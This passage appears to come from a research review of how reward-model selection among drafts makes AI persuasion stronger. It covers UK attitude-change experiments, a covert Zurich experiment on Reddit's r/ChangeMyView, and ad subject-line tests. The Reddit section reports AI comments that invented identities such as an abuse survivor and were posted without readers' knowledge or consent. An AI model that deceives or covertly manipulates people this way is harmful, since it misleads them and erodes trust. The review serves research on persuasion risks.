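Records of winning arguments avoid the problem of outside raters, because the person who awards a delta is the one whose view changed. But awarding a delta is also a public gesture in a community that values good-faith debate. Freeborn and colleagues caution that the poster alone decides whether to award one, and that deltas almost certainly miss smaller changes of mind. They found that replies that conceded a point or showed empathy were more likely to earn a delta, while using logic and evidence had a slightly negative association with earning one.

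In the British experiments, by contrast, telling the model to rely on facts and evidence made it more persuasive. The two findings don't directly conflict, because the British result comes from random assignment, while the other is an association among replies that people chose to write. Still, scorers trained on the two kinds of data could rank the same drafts differently. In the bus-lane example, a scorer trained on deltas might score reply D, which agrees that the buses are empty now, above reply B, which gives passenger figures.

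Clicks are further removed from attitudes. A headline that withholds a surprising fact may get many clicks from readers whose opinions don't change, so even perfect predictions of those clicks would not measure persuasion. Purchases are closer to what a seller wants, but sales records can include purchases that the message did not cause. If a company sent one version mainly to loyal customers, that version will look effective even if those customers would have bought anyway. Assigning versions at random removes this error.

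### Learning from measured attitude change

A scorer trained on people's attitudes before and after they read an argument predicts the outcome that persuasion experiments measure. Labruna and colleagues trained a version of their neural network on data from the AI company Anthropic. In each of the 3,939 cases, a person rated their agreement with a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument and rated their agreement again. The network's typical error was 0.82 points, while language models that received only a prompt were off by about 1.5 points.

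Much of that advantage could come from learning how much people usually change their minds. A program that predicted the average change for everyone might also beat a model that predicted dramatic changes of mind, but it couldn't rank two arguments. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on far more data: 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. Their best model's predictions for new studies were 36% more closely aligned with the distribution of people's answers. This also measures how well a model describes an audience, and a model could improve on it without getting better at choosing between drafts.

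The main obstacle to learning such a ranking is that people vary so much. Suppose two messages differ by 2pp in their true effect, and readers' attitudes afterwards have a standard deviation of 20 points, even after adjusting for their starting views. A researcher would need about 1,600 readers per message to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. In a live conversation, each reply has only one reader. A reward model must therefore find features that many replies share, such as the use of figures, and estimate their average effect on attitudes. It may learn that figures usually help but still be unable to tell which of two replies full of figures is more persuasive.

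A reward model can also learn accurately from surveys and then choose badly for a real campaign. *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response* (2024) gives the example of a message that works best on highly educated people. If the survey includes too many of these people, the message that does best in it may not be the best one for the public. The paper cites evidence that such differences between people tend to be small, but it considers correlations from 0.1 to 0.9 between messages' effects in surveys and in real campaigns.

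Researchers can test a scorer by comparing selected replies with the base condition, without measuring the effect of every draft, but this also requires many participants. If selection adds 1pp and individual attitudes vary as before, the comparison needs about 6,300 people in each group. A study with a few hundred participants could easily miss a gain of the size that the Reddit results suggest.

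## The UK experiments with a reward model trained on attitude change

The British experiments had enough participants to detect a gain from selection of about one percentage point. Hackenburg and colleagues ran three studies between December 2024 and May 2025. No model used selection in Study 1, but conversations from that study were used to train the scorer. Studies 2 and 3 compared generators with and without selection. The three studies had almost 77,000 participants in total but 42,357 different people, because many took part in more than one study.

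### Training the scorer

The reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers fine-tuned through OpenAI's service on 56,283 persuasive conversations from Study 1. They trained it to read a conversation up to some point and predict how persuasive the conversation would turn out to be.

Participants reported their attitudes only before and after a whole conversation, so the reward model had to infer which kinds of reply had changed those attitudes.

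Studies 2 and 3 used the same 697 policy positions as the second round of conversations in Study 1. That round had about 26,000 persuasive conversations, or about 37 per position, so the reward model had probably learned from examples about nearly every issue it later scored. A campaign on a new policy would have no such examples, so selection might work less well.

In Study 2, the researchers tested selection on two open models from Meta, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-405B, which have 8 billion and 405 billion weights. After training both for ordinary conversation on 100,000 general dialogues, they compared four versions of each: the base condition, selection alone, supervised fine-tuning on successful conversations, and selection among drafts from the fine-tuned model. They also tested developer post-trained models as released, but compared only the base condition and selection for these.

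### How much selection added

The table gives each generator's persuasive effect compared with the control group. The last column gives a rough 95% margin of error for the gain, calculated from the standard errors that Hackenburg and colleagues report for groups of models. The two versions of GPT-4o date from August 2024 and March 2025.

| Generator | Drafts per turn | Base (pp) | With selection (pp) | Gain (pp) | Margin (pp) |
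|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2: Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 5.93 | 8.97 | +3.04 | ±1.1 |
| Study 2: Llama-3.1-405B | 12 | 7.64 | 9.76 | +2.12 | ±0.8 |
| Study 2: GPT-3.5 | 12 | 8.38 | 8.09 | −0.29 | ±1.7 |
| Study 2: GPT-4o (August 2024) | 12 | 8.55 | 8.40 | −0.15 | ±1.7 |
| Study 2: GPT-4.5 | 12 | 11.44 | 11.50 | +0.06 | ±1.7 |
| Study 3: GPT-4o (August 2024) | 20 | 8.62 | 8.89 | +0.27 | ±0.9 |
| Study 3: Grok-3 | 20 | 9.05 | 9.66 | +0.61 | ±1.4 |
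| Study 3: GPT-4.5 | 20 | 10.51 | 11.78 | +1.27 | ±0.9 |
| Study 3: GPT-4o (March 2025) | 20 | 11.76 | 12.74 | +0.98 | ±0.9 |

Selection clearly helped the Llama models, adding 2.32pp, or about a third, to a base effect of 7.3pp across both models, including their fine-tuned versions. Among chat-tuned models, the persuasive effect rose by 1.83pp for each tenfold increase in training compute, so selection added about as much as an 18-fold increase in compute would.

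Developer post-trained models gained much less, with an average change of −0.08pp in Study 2 and +0.80pp in Study 3. Weighting the two studies by their precision gives a gain of 0.63pp on a base effect of 9.8pp, or about 6%. Study 2 had only about 2,000 participants in each group for these models, too few to reliably detect a gain below about 1.4pp, so the difference between the studies could be due to chance. Study 3 used 20 drafts instead of 12, but this explains little of the difference because it should increase the gain by only about 15%.

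Supervised fine-tuning added a statistically insignificant 0.26pp, and selection worked about equally well with and without it. Imitating successful conversations may have failed because some of them succeeded only because the reader was easy to persuade. The researchers adjusted for participants' starting views and backgrounds, but this can't fully remove the problem. A reward model is also trained on conversations that failed, which may help it identify what makes a conversation persuasive.

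The paper's abstract reports that post-training made models up to 51% more persuasive. That figure matches the largest relative gain in the table, the smaller Llama model's rise from 5.93pp to 8.97pp with selection. The increase was 28% for the larger Llama model and 3% to 12% for the developer post-trained models in Study 3.

With selection, Llama-3.1-8B was also more persuasive than Llama-3.1-405B without it, although Meta had used about 50 times as much computing power to train the larger model. Hackenburg and colleagues say the small model with selection was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They see a risk that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems this way and avoid the safeguards on the largest commercial models.

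But the complete system wasn't small, because a fine-tuned GPT-4o scored every draft. Someone who can run GPT-4o 12 times per turn as a scorer could have it write one reply instead and persuade people about as well. The stronger version of the warning depends on whether a small open model could be trained to do the scoring, which these comparisons did not test. An operator would also need a large set of conversations with measured attitudes, which cost more to collect than the drafts do to generate.

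### Why the gain differed between models

The formula for the expected gain, ρσm(n), provides a rough check on these results. Dividing a measured gain by m(n) gives the ρσ needed to produce it. If each conversation had involved only one choice, ρσ would be 1.42pp for the Llama models (2.32 divided by 1.63) and 0.43pp for the developer post-trained models in Study 3 (0.80 divided by 1.87). If ρ were 0.3, the standard deviation of the Llama drafts' true effects would have to be 4.7pp, which seems high for replies to the same prompt.

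However, the system made about seven choices per conversation. If the gains from these choices added up, a ρσ of 0.20pp per reply would be enough for the Llama models. With a ρ of 0.3, this requires a standard deviation of only about 0.7pp. The true value probably lies between these extremes, since later replies partly repeat the work of earlier ones. Even a fairly inaccurate scorer could therefore have produced the gain that Hackenburg and colleagues measured.

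The formula can't show whether developer post-trained models gained less because of a smaller σ or a smaller ρ. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that σ was smaller, because the companies' training may make a model's replies more consistent and so leave the reward model less to choose between. They cite a comparison of how widely the reward model's scores varied across each generator's drafts.

This comparison measures the spread of the reward model's predictions, not of the drafts' true effects, so it can't show whether a better scorer would increase the gain. If the predictions are right on average, their standard deviation equals ρσ. A narrow spread could therefore mean that the drafts would all persuade about equally well (a small σ), or that they differ in ways the reward model doesn't detect (a small ρ), in which case a better scorer would help. To distinguish these explanations, researchers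 would have to measure the effects of different drafts on people, for example by sometimes sending a draft chosen at random and checking how well its score predicts the outcome.

A limit on how far people can be persuaded is a less convincing explanation, because the most persuasive models should then have gained the least from selection. In Study 3, GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o had the largest effects without selection and also gained the most from it, although the margins of error are too wide to establish a trend. The reward model's unfamiliarity with a generator's writing doesn't explain the pattern either. The reward model was trained mostly on conversations with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, yet selection added little to that version's persuasiveness in either study.

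Selection may have helped the Llama models mainly by removing weak drafts. A model with only basic training in conversation may sometimes fail to address what the participant wrote or stray from its own argument, and discarding such replies would make it more persuasive. Developer post-trained models probably make these mistakes less often. If this explanation is right, a scorer that only rejected incoherent replies, without assessing persuasiveness, would give the Llama models part of the same gain.

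Hackenburg and colleagues argue that their results probably understate how much selection can increase persuasion, because all the drafts at each turn came from the same prompt. For example, one conversation might use only storytelling prompts and another only prompts that asked for facts. If the reward model could choose among drafts written under different prompts, the drafts would vary more and the gain could be larger.

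But an operator can use much of that variation without a reward model, by choosing the best prompt. Of the eight prompts, the one that emphasised facts and evidence worked best, and the worst was 1.53pp less persuasive than the basic instruction to persuade. An operator who already uses the best prompt would gain from mixing prompts only if the reward model could predict when another strategy would work better for a particular reader.

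The researchers also estimated what an operator could achieve by combining everything they had tested. They used a statistical model to predict each conversation's effect from its generator, prompt, use of personal information and post-training, then picked out the 500 with the highest predictions. Those conversations had a measured effect of 15.9pp, compared with an average of 9.4pp. About 30% of the claims in them were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. These conversations differed from the average in several ways at once, so the estimate doesn't show how much best-of-n selection contributed.

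### More claims and more errors

To find out how selection changed the text, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o extract every fact-checkable claim from the AI models' messages. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. For 198 messages, they compared these results with the judgements of two professional fact-checkers. The correlation was 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy. All 198 messages came from GPT-4o without selection, so the comparison does not show how reliable the ratings were for the Llama models.

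The table shows how selection and fine-tuning changed the conversations. An asterisk marks changes that were not statistically significant.

| Change tested | Claims per conversation | Share of accurate claims (pp) | Persuasive effect (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection, Llama models | +1.15 | −2.22 | +2.32 |
| Fine-tuning, Llama models | +0.42 | +4.89 | +0.26* |
| Selection, developer post-trained models, Study 2 | +0.11* | −1.20* | −0.08* |
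| Selection, developer post-trained models, Study 3 | +0.32* | −0.30* | +0.80 |

For the Llama models, selection increased information density, the number of fact-checkable claims per conversation. Participants rated these conversations 3.28 points more informative on a 100-point scale. The reward model was not instructed to prefer such claims, so it apparently learned from past conversations that replies with more of them tended to be more persuasive.

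Hackenburg and colleagues see information density as a key reason why some AI models and methods persuade better than others, and estimate that it explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the conditions they tested. But it seems to explain much less of the gain from selection. When they compared prompts, each additional claim was associated with a 0.30pp larger effect. At that rate, 1.15 more claims would add about 0.35pp, or 15% of the 2.32pp gain. At the upper end of their margin of error, 0.38pp per claim, the share would be 19%.

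Most of the gain must then come from something other than the number of claims. The reward model may have selected messages with more relevant or more impressive-sounding facts, better answers to the participant's objections, or a more suitable tone.

Selection reduced accuracy slightly but increased the number of claims, so participants probably read more true statements as well as more false ones. If a Llama model makes five claims per conversation and 75% are accurate, which is close to the averages in Study 2, selection would add about 0.7 accurate claims and 0.4 inaccurate ones.

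Other choices reduced accuracy far more. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was given the prompt that emphasised facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. For developer post-trained models, selection caused no significant loss of accuracy in either study. The Study 2 estimate is too imprecise to rule out a loss as large as the Llama models', but the Study 3 estimate makes a loss that large unlikely.

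Fine-tuning made the Llama models more accurate, probably because many of the conversations they imitated came from GPT-4o. In Study 1, 85% of GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 74% for the larger Llama model and 69% for the smaller one. If the effects of fine-tuning and selection on accuracy simply add up, a Llama model with both would be about 2.7pp more accurate than the base model. It would also be about as persuasive as a model with selection alone. A system can therefore use selection for persuasiveness and still be more accurate than the base model, even though selection itself tends to pick less accurate replies.

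### Whether false claims help to persuade

The reward model might have chosen false claims because they persuade people, or errors might be more common in drafts that contain many claims. Hackenburg and colleagues find some evidence for the second explanation. In Study 2, they compared Llama-3.1-405B under the ordinary prompt for facts with the same model told to use fabricated information. The instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.51pp but did not make the model more persuasive (estimated change −0.73pp, 95% confidence interval −1.74pp to +0.28pp).

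This is a weak test of whether false claims make a model more persuasive, because the share of false claims barely rose. Conversations under the facts prompt in Study 2 contained about nine claims on average, so an increase of 2.51pp means roughly one more false claim in every four or five conversations. The effect might be very different if half of the model's claims were false.

The researchers also compared the average attitude change in every condition with the number of claims and the number of inaccurate claims. With the total number of claims held constant, more inaccurate claims were not associated with greater persuasion in any study. In Study 3, each additional inaccurate claim was associated with 0.30 percentage points less attitude change. This comparison covers a much wider range of accuracy than the experiment with fabricated information, but it is less conclusive because a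 model that makes more errors may also write worse arguments.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants seemed largely unable to tell the two apart. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

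If readers respond to true and false claims in the same way, a reward model trained on their attitudes will not learn to score true claims higher. It will give higher scores to drafts with many claims, and accuracy will fall whenever those drafts contain a larger share of errors. An operator who wants accurate messages would need a separate check, such as discarding drafts with false claims before ranking the rest.

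Such a check might not remove most of the benefit. If half of 12 drafts failed it, the reward model would choose from the remaining six. Under the normal model, this would keep 78% of the gain, provided the discarded drafts were no more persuasive than the rest. However, the operator would have to check facts while the reader waited.

### Scoring with personal information

A reward model should be better at choosing a reply for a particular reader if it has information about them. Hackenburg and colleagues included personal information in about half of the reward model's training conversations. This information consisted of the participant's starting attitude and written explanation, and nine details such as age, education, party, political knowledge and trust in AI. In Studies 2 and 3, they randomly varied whether the reward model received this information about the participant.

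Personal information increased the persuasive effect slightly. The increase was 0.89pp for the Llama models with selection alone and 0.94pp for those with both selection and fine-tuning. For developer post-trained models with selection, it was 0.78pp in Study 2 and 0.35pp in Study 3, and neither increase was statistically significant. The average of the four estimates, weighted by precision, is about 0.67pp.

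Better scoring may not explain all of this increase. In Study 3, personalisation also added 0.77pp in the base condition, where no reward model chose the replies. The generator may therefore have written better drafts when it had the information, and the comparison doesn't separate that effect from any improvement in ranking.

Hackenburg and colleagues take the small effect of personalisation as evidence that people respond to messages in broadly similar ways. If so, a reward model can choose well by learning what works on most people, and knowing more about the reader adds little to ρ. But the details they collected about readers were fairly general. A system that had talked with someone for months might know which arguments that person had already rejected, and the experiments did not test selection with that kind of knowledge.

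### Dropouts and lasting effects

Comparisons between groups can be biased if different kinds of people drop out of each one. In Study 2, 4.1% of participants who talked with a developer post-trained model using selection did not give their final attitudes, compared with 2.8% in the base condition, a statistically significant difference. The differences for the Llama models and in Study 3 were smaller and could be due to chance.

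To check whether dropout affected the results, the researchers assumed that everyone who left had kept their starting attitude. The gain from selection fell only slightly, from 2.32pp to 2.22pp for the Llama models and from 0.63pp to 0.56pp for the developer post-trained ones. In Study 3, selection raised the dropout rate by about 0.4 percentage points. If those extra dropouts were the only difference between the groups, each would have needed to finish 200 points below everyone else to create a false gain of 0.80pp, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. Uneven dropout therefore can't plausibly explain the whole gain.

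There is much less evidence about whether the gain lasts. The researchers followed up with participants after a month only in Study 1, which they ran before introducing selection. If the extra persuasion from selection faded at the same rate as the overall effect of the Study 1 conversations, about 0.8 to 1.0pp would remain for the Llama models.

Another result from Study 1 shows why it may not fade at the same rate. Some participants read a single 200-word message from GPT-4o instead of having a conversation with it. Immediately afterwards, the conversation was 2.94pp more persuasive than the message, an advantage about the same size as the Llama models' gain from selection. After a month, that advantage had almost disappeared, although both still had an effect (3.17pp for the conversation and 3.00pp for the message).

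### Newer models without selection

Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues tested six newer AI models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, against human persuaders. The first three of their four experiments measured attitudes to UK policies on the same kind of 100-point scale as before, and all the AI models were prompted to persuade with information. The paper's methods section describes the models and their prompts but doesn't mention choosing among drafts.

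| Persuader | Effect on attitudes (pp) |
|---|---|
| Laypeople recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Laypeople who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 to 14, depending on the analysis |

The human experts had strong incentives and time to prepare, but they persuaded people less than the AI did, even after coaching. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They helped to choose the issues and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them spent about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

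The AI models' advantage seems to come largely from how much they write and how fast. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, they made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and were no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

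The newer models' average effect was slightly larger than the 12.74pp that the best generator reached with selection in 2025, but the comparison is inexact because the two sets of experiments used different issues and participants. The two versions of GPT-4o in Study 3 can be compared more directly. Their effects differed by 3.50pp, so OpenAI's later training of the model made more difference than selection did for any generator in the table.

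For an operator who can use the latest commercial models, switching to a better model may increase persuasion more than generating 20 drafts per turn. Selection matters more to an operator limited to a weaker model. The developer post-trained models in the selection experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so their average gain of 0.63pp is only a rough guide to the gain from selection with 2026 models. Newer models might write more uniform drafts, which would reduce the gain, or a stronger reward model might detect differences that the 2025 version did not.

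The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with a control conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, and professional canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence. A scorer trained to predict donations would need donation data like this, because a reply that improves someone's opinion of a charity may not make them give.

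Among participants who answered again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI models' average effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9pp to 1.9pp. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. If the Llama models' 2.32pp gain from selection shrank in proportion to the effect on attitudes, it would fall to about 0.3pp, which is too small for most experiments to detect.

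Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 example transcripts from these experiments but withheld the rest. One reason they give is that transcripts annotated with changes in attitude could be used to train persuasion models. The 2025 reward model depended on such data, so withholding it makes the method harder to copy. People can still use an AI judge to select messages, since that doesn't require this data.

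## The Reddit field experiment with an AI judge

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite arguments against their own opinions. The people they targeted did not know they were in an experiment. An AI judge picked each comment from 16 drafts. The researchers circulated an anonymous extended abstract about the study, *Can AI Change Your View?*, but later decided not to publish their results.

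### From post to comment

The system handled each new post in six steps:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, searched the web and filtered out posts that required knowledge of anything after December 2023, when the training data of the oldest model ended.
2. The software randomly assigned the post to one of three arms, balancing them by topic and readability. In the generic arm, the generator saw only the post. In the personalised arm, it also received a profile of the poster. In the "community aligned" arm, the generator was a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas, the forum's mark for a changed view.
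3. In the personalised arm only, another language model read up to 100 of the poster's most recent posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
4. The generator wrote 16 replies. In the generic and personalised arms, the researchers used a combination of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.
5. An AI judge ranked the drafts in a single-elimination tournament.
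6. A semi-automated account posted the winner after a random delay of between 10 minutes and three hours. A researcher reviewed every comment for harmful content, but nothing told readers that an AI model had written it.

The researchers do not name the judge, describe its instructions or report how accurate it was, so it is unclear how often the tournament eliminated the best draft.

### Delta rates

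A delta means that the poster reconsidered or modified their view, not necessarily that they gave it up. In one example from the abstract, a poster wanted higher pay for teachers of subjects with staff shortages. A reply warned that this would cause resentment between colleagues, and the poster gave it a delta for raising factors they had ignored. The delta rate is therefore the share of comments that made the poster at least reconsider their view, and it can't be converted into percentage points on an attitude scale.

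| Source of comments | Delta rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Generic arm | 17% | 12–23% |
| Personalised arm | 18% | 13–25% |
| Fine-tuned ("community aligned") arm | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human commenters | 3% | 2–3% |

These rates imply about 70 deltas across 478 posts, or 15% overall. Totals in press reports imply a much lower rate. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* (2025), the researchers counted 137 deltas on 1,783 comments, or 7.7%.

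The two figures cover different sets of comments. The abstract's analysis began with 1,061 posts but left out 583 that were later deleted. The researchers wrote the abstract while the experiment was still running, so the total of 1,783 probably includes later comments. It may also include several comments on the same post. Reddit's spam filters had shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts, which normally hides an account's comments from other users, so some of the comments may have had no readers.

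The numbers still don't fully match. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed a public archive of 1,532 of the comments and counted 1,515 separate threads, far more than 1,061. If nearly every comment was in a different thread, repeated comments on the same post explain little of the gap.

Leaving out deleted posts could have inflated the results if people whose views had changed were less likely to delete their posts. Random assignment doesn't prevent this bias, because the deletions came afterwards. But even if none of the 583 discarded posts had produced a delta, the average rate across all 1,061 would be about 6.6%, more than twice the human rate.

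### The comparison with human commenters

The researchers concluded that their AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, but they did not randomly assign posts to receive a human or an AI reply. They calculated the human rate from people's direct replies to posts, counting a delta awarded anywhere in the discussion that followed. People choose which posts to answer, and some may put little effort into a reply. The AI comments had a median length of 226 words and answered only posts that passed the filter. They also appeared quickly, although the researchers report that their results held after they accounted for the time between post and comment.

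Comparing the AI arms with individual users partly accounts for differences in effort. Among users who had written at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment, the personalised arm's delta rate was in the 99th percentile, the generic arm's in the 98th and the fine-tuned arm's in the 88th. Among experts, who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year, the percentiles were 98, 96 and 75. Careless human commenters therefore can't fully explain the gap between the AI and human delta rates.

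The AI models may also have had an advantage over honest people. The planned prompt prohibited lying about facts and real events but allowed the model to "make up a persona and share details about your past experiences". Willison, in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, suggests that the study may show only that debaters, human or AI, do better when they can invent a life story. Hackenburg and colleagues made a fairer comparison in later experiments with canvassers and debaters by randomly assigning participants to human or AI persuaders, and the AI models were again more persuasive.

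The Zurich results also come from people who had asked for counterarguments. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One chatbot argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. Over eight weeks, this moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The Zurich accounts hid who had written the comments but not that the comments were meant to persuade, so their success is weak evidence of how well AI can persuade people who haven't asked for counterarguments.

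### What the tournament contributed

The study can't show how much selection added to the delta rates, because every arm used the tournament and none posted unselected drafts for comparison.

As a rough calculation, suppose that the 16 drafts' chances of winning a delta had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, an invented figure, and that ρ was 0.35, similar to the values for the AI scorers that Labruna and colleagues tested on arguments from the same forum. Selection would then have added about 3 points (0.35 × 5 × 1.77). A single draft in the generic arm would have won a delta about 14% of the time instead of 17%, still far above the human rate.

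The study was too small to detect a contribution of that size, even with a base condition. Distinguishing 14% from 17% with 80% power would take about 2,300 posts in each group, and each had only about 160. With so few, the researchers could have reliably detected an effect of selection only if it had raised the rate from about 7% to 17%.

The British experiments suggest that the judge's selection contributed only modestly. Selection in those experiments made developer post-trained models only about 6% more persuasive, even though the scorer had been trained on measured attitude change. The Zurich judge may have had more varied drafts to choose from, since three models wrote for the generic and personalised arms. But if it mainly learned to favour the best model's style, an operator could get much of the same gain by using that model alone.

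The fine-tuned arm used the same kind of tournament but won deltas at only half the rate of the other arms. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the generic and fine-tuned arms only about 4% of the time, so the fine-tuned generator was probably worse, and selection evidently couldn't make up for that.

Fine-tuning may have failed here for the same reason as in Britain, which is that some of the successful examples worked because the reader was easy to persuade. The fine-tuned model may also have written 16 similar drafts, leaving the judge little to choose from, or the judge may have been worse at ranking comments in the forum's style. The researchers would have needed to post unselected drafts from both kinds of generator to separate these explanations.

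The study also can't show whether personal information helped. The personalised arm did about one percentage point better than the generic arm, with a margin of error from roughly 7 points worse to 9 points better.

### Consent and invented identities

The posters had not agreed to take part. The forum moderators' announcement of the experiment, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), lists comments in which the AI claimed to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 42.9% of the archived comments claimed an identity or personal experience. They used an AI model to label the comments and found no systematic errors when they checked 100 examples.

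In their prompt for the model that profiled the posters, the researchers also falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

In April 2024, the university's ethics committee received an application for four studies on whether AI could reduce political polarisation, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. One of the studies involved online forums, and the committee called it "exceptionally challenging". Its non-binding advice to the researchers was to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and fully comply with the platform's rules. The moderators say the researchers later switched from arguments based on values to personalised and fine-tuned ones without consulting the committee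 again.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators filed a complaint with the university, asking it to apologise and to advise against publication. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning, but considered the risks minimal and said that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. The moderators told the forum's users about the experiment on 26 April.

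The researchers argued that a realistic test required people to be unaware of it. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* quotes a comment in which they said the potential benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company was preparing formal legal demands.

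The researchers then apologised, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data. The university promised an investigation and stricter reviews, including coordination with online communities before future experiments. Neither Reddit nor the university appears to have announced how the legal demands or the investigation ended. Other researchers can still study the comments because Reddit allowed the moderators to release the archive that Jaidka and Ahmed analysed.

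### Objections to deception and to selection

Most of the criticism concerned deception and consent. The information scientist Casey Fiesler, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), disagreed that deceiving people in online communities without their consent was low-risk. Sara Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell University, worried that members would no longer trust that they were talking to people, and that the forum could not work without that trust.

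In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst says research without prior consent can be justified if no other method would answer the question and the knowledge is worth it. She says researchers must then tell participants as soon as possible, explain why they did not ask first, and let them withdraw their data. She would also have required the moderators' permission. She thinks the use of an invented trauma therapist probably meant the study was not low-risk.

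All these objections would apply equally if the system had written only one draft. An account that falsely claimed to be an abuse survivor would have deceived the same people without their consent even if it had posted its first draft. The British experiments also selected among drafts, but their participants had signed up for a study. The dispute therefore doesn't settle whether selecting the most persuasive draft would by itself make a truthful, openly AI-written comment manipulative.

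Selection could still have made the deception more common. If the judge rated personal stories as more persuasive, drafts with an invented past would have won more often than if one of the 16 candidates had been picked at random. Jaidka and Ahmed's figure of 42.9% can't show whether this happened, because the archive contains only comments the accounts posted. Testing it would require the 15 losing drafts from each tournament.

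## Choosing among drafts in advertising and political campaigns

Advertisers and political campaigns routinely choose among drafts, but usually to get clicks, donations or sales rather than to change beliefs. These are easier to measure, because a company can count clicks without asking people about their attitudes. Click counts can still mislead a company that wants sales, since many people click on things they don't buy.

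Advertisers and campaigns also usually choose a message once for a whole audience, while the British system chose a new reply at every turn of a conversation. *Let AI Entertain You* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports that Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, emailed each post about 600 times on average but chose its subject line only once. Choosing once lets an operator use the same drafting and scoring for many recipients, and test versions on some of them first. But a message chosen for everyone can't answer one reader's objection. Choosing once also applies less selection, since picking the best of four drafts shifts a generator's output by at most 0.64 nats, compared with up to 11 nats over a seven-turn British conversation.

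### Predicting clicks before sending

Nextdoor's emails show users a post from a neighbour, and the subject line used to be the post's opening words. Zeng and colleagues, who worked for the company, had ChatGPT write an alternative subject line. They trained a reward model on about 50,000 pairs of subject lines whose click rates had clearly differed in A/B tests, then used it to choose between the opening words and ChatGPT's line for each new post.

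When the company used ChatGPT's lines for every post, they did worse than the post's own opening words. In one case, the opening words "There is a petition in Papillion to try and get" had a click rate 1.8 times that of ChatGPT's "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!" The table shows visits to Nextdoor relative to those produced by the opening words.

| How the system produced the subject line | Change in visits |
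|---|---|
| ChatGPT wrote it freely | −6.5% |
| ChatGPT extracted it from the post | −2.8% |
| The reward model chose between ChatGPT's extract and the opening words | +1.0% |

The improvement from −2.8% to +1.0% overstates what choosing among one generator's drafts would add, because the system could also reject ChatGPT's line and keep the neighbour's own opening words. The reward model's reported error rates imply that it kept those words for nearly four in five of the posts used to check it. It picked the better line in 67% of pairs, but always keeping the opening words would have been right in about 60%.

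Zeng and colleagues also tried choosing among more drafts from ChatGPT. The best of five scored 1.42 times as high as a single draft on the reward model. In a live test, however, choosing from the larger set showed no clear gain over choosing between two lines. The researchers suggest that noise in that test may have hidden a benefit, but inflated scores for the winning drafts would also explain the result.

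Headlines are similarly hard to rank in advance. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) used 17,681 headline tests that the US publisher Upworthy ran between 2013 and 2015. A model fine-tuned on past results identified the headline with the highest click rate in 47% of new tests, compared with 33% for random guessing. GPT-4, given only a prompt and a few examples, did so in 40%. Even a perfect predictor would score below 100%, because chance sometimes gave a weaker headline the highest click rate.

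Commercial tools offered this kind of prediction before language models became common. Oracle's *Using AI Subject Line and Copywriting Tools Successfully* explains that Persado and Jacquard analyse years of campaigns to find words associated with better results, and recommends the tools for senders with at least a million active subscribers. Such associations can mislead because, as *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (2025) warns, time trends may affect both what a company writes and how people respond. For example, a shop that writes "gift" mostly in December may credit the word with sales that Christmas caused.

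### Training a generator on past winners

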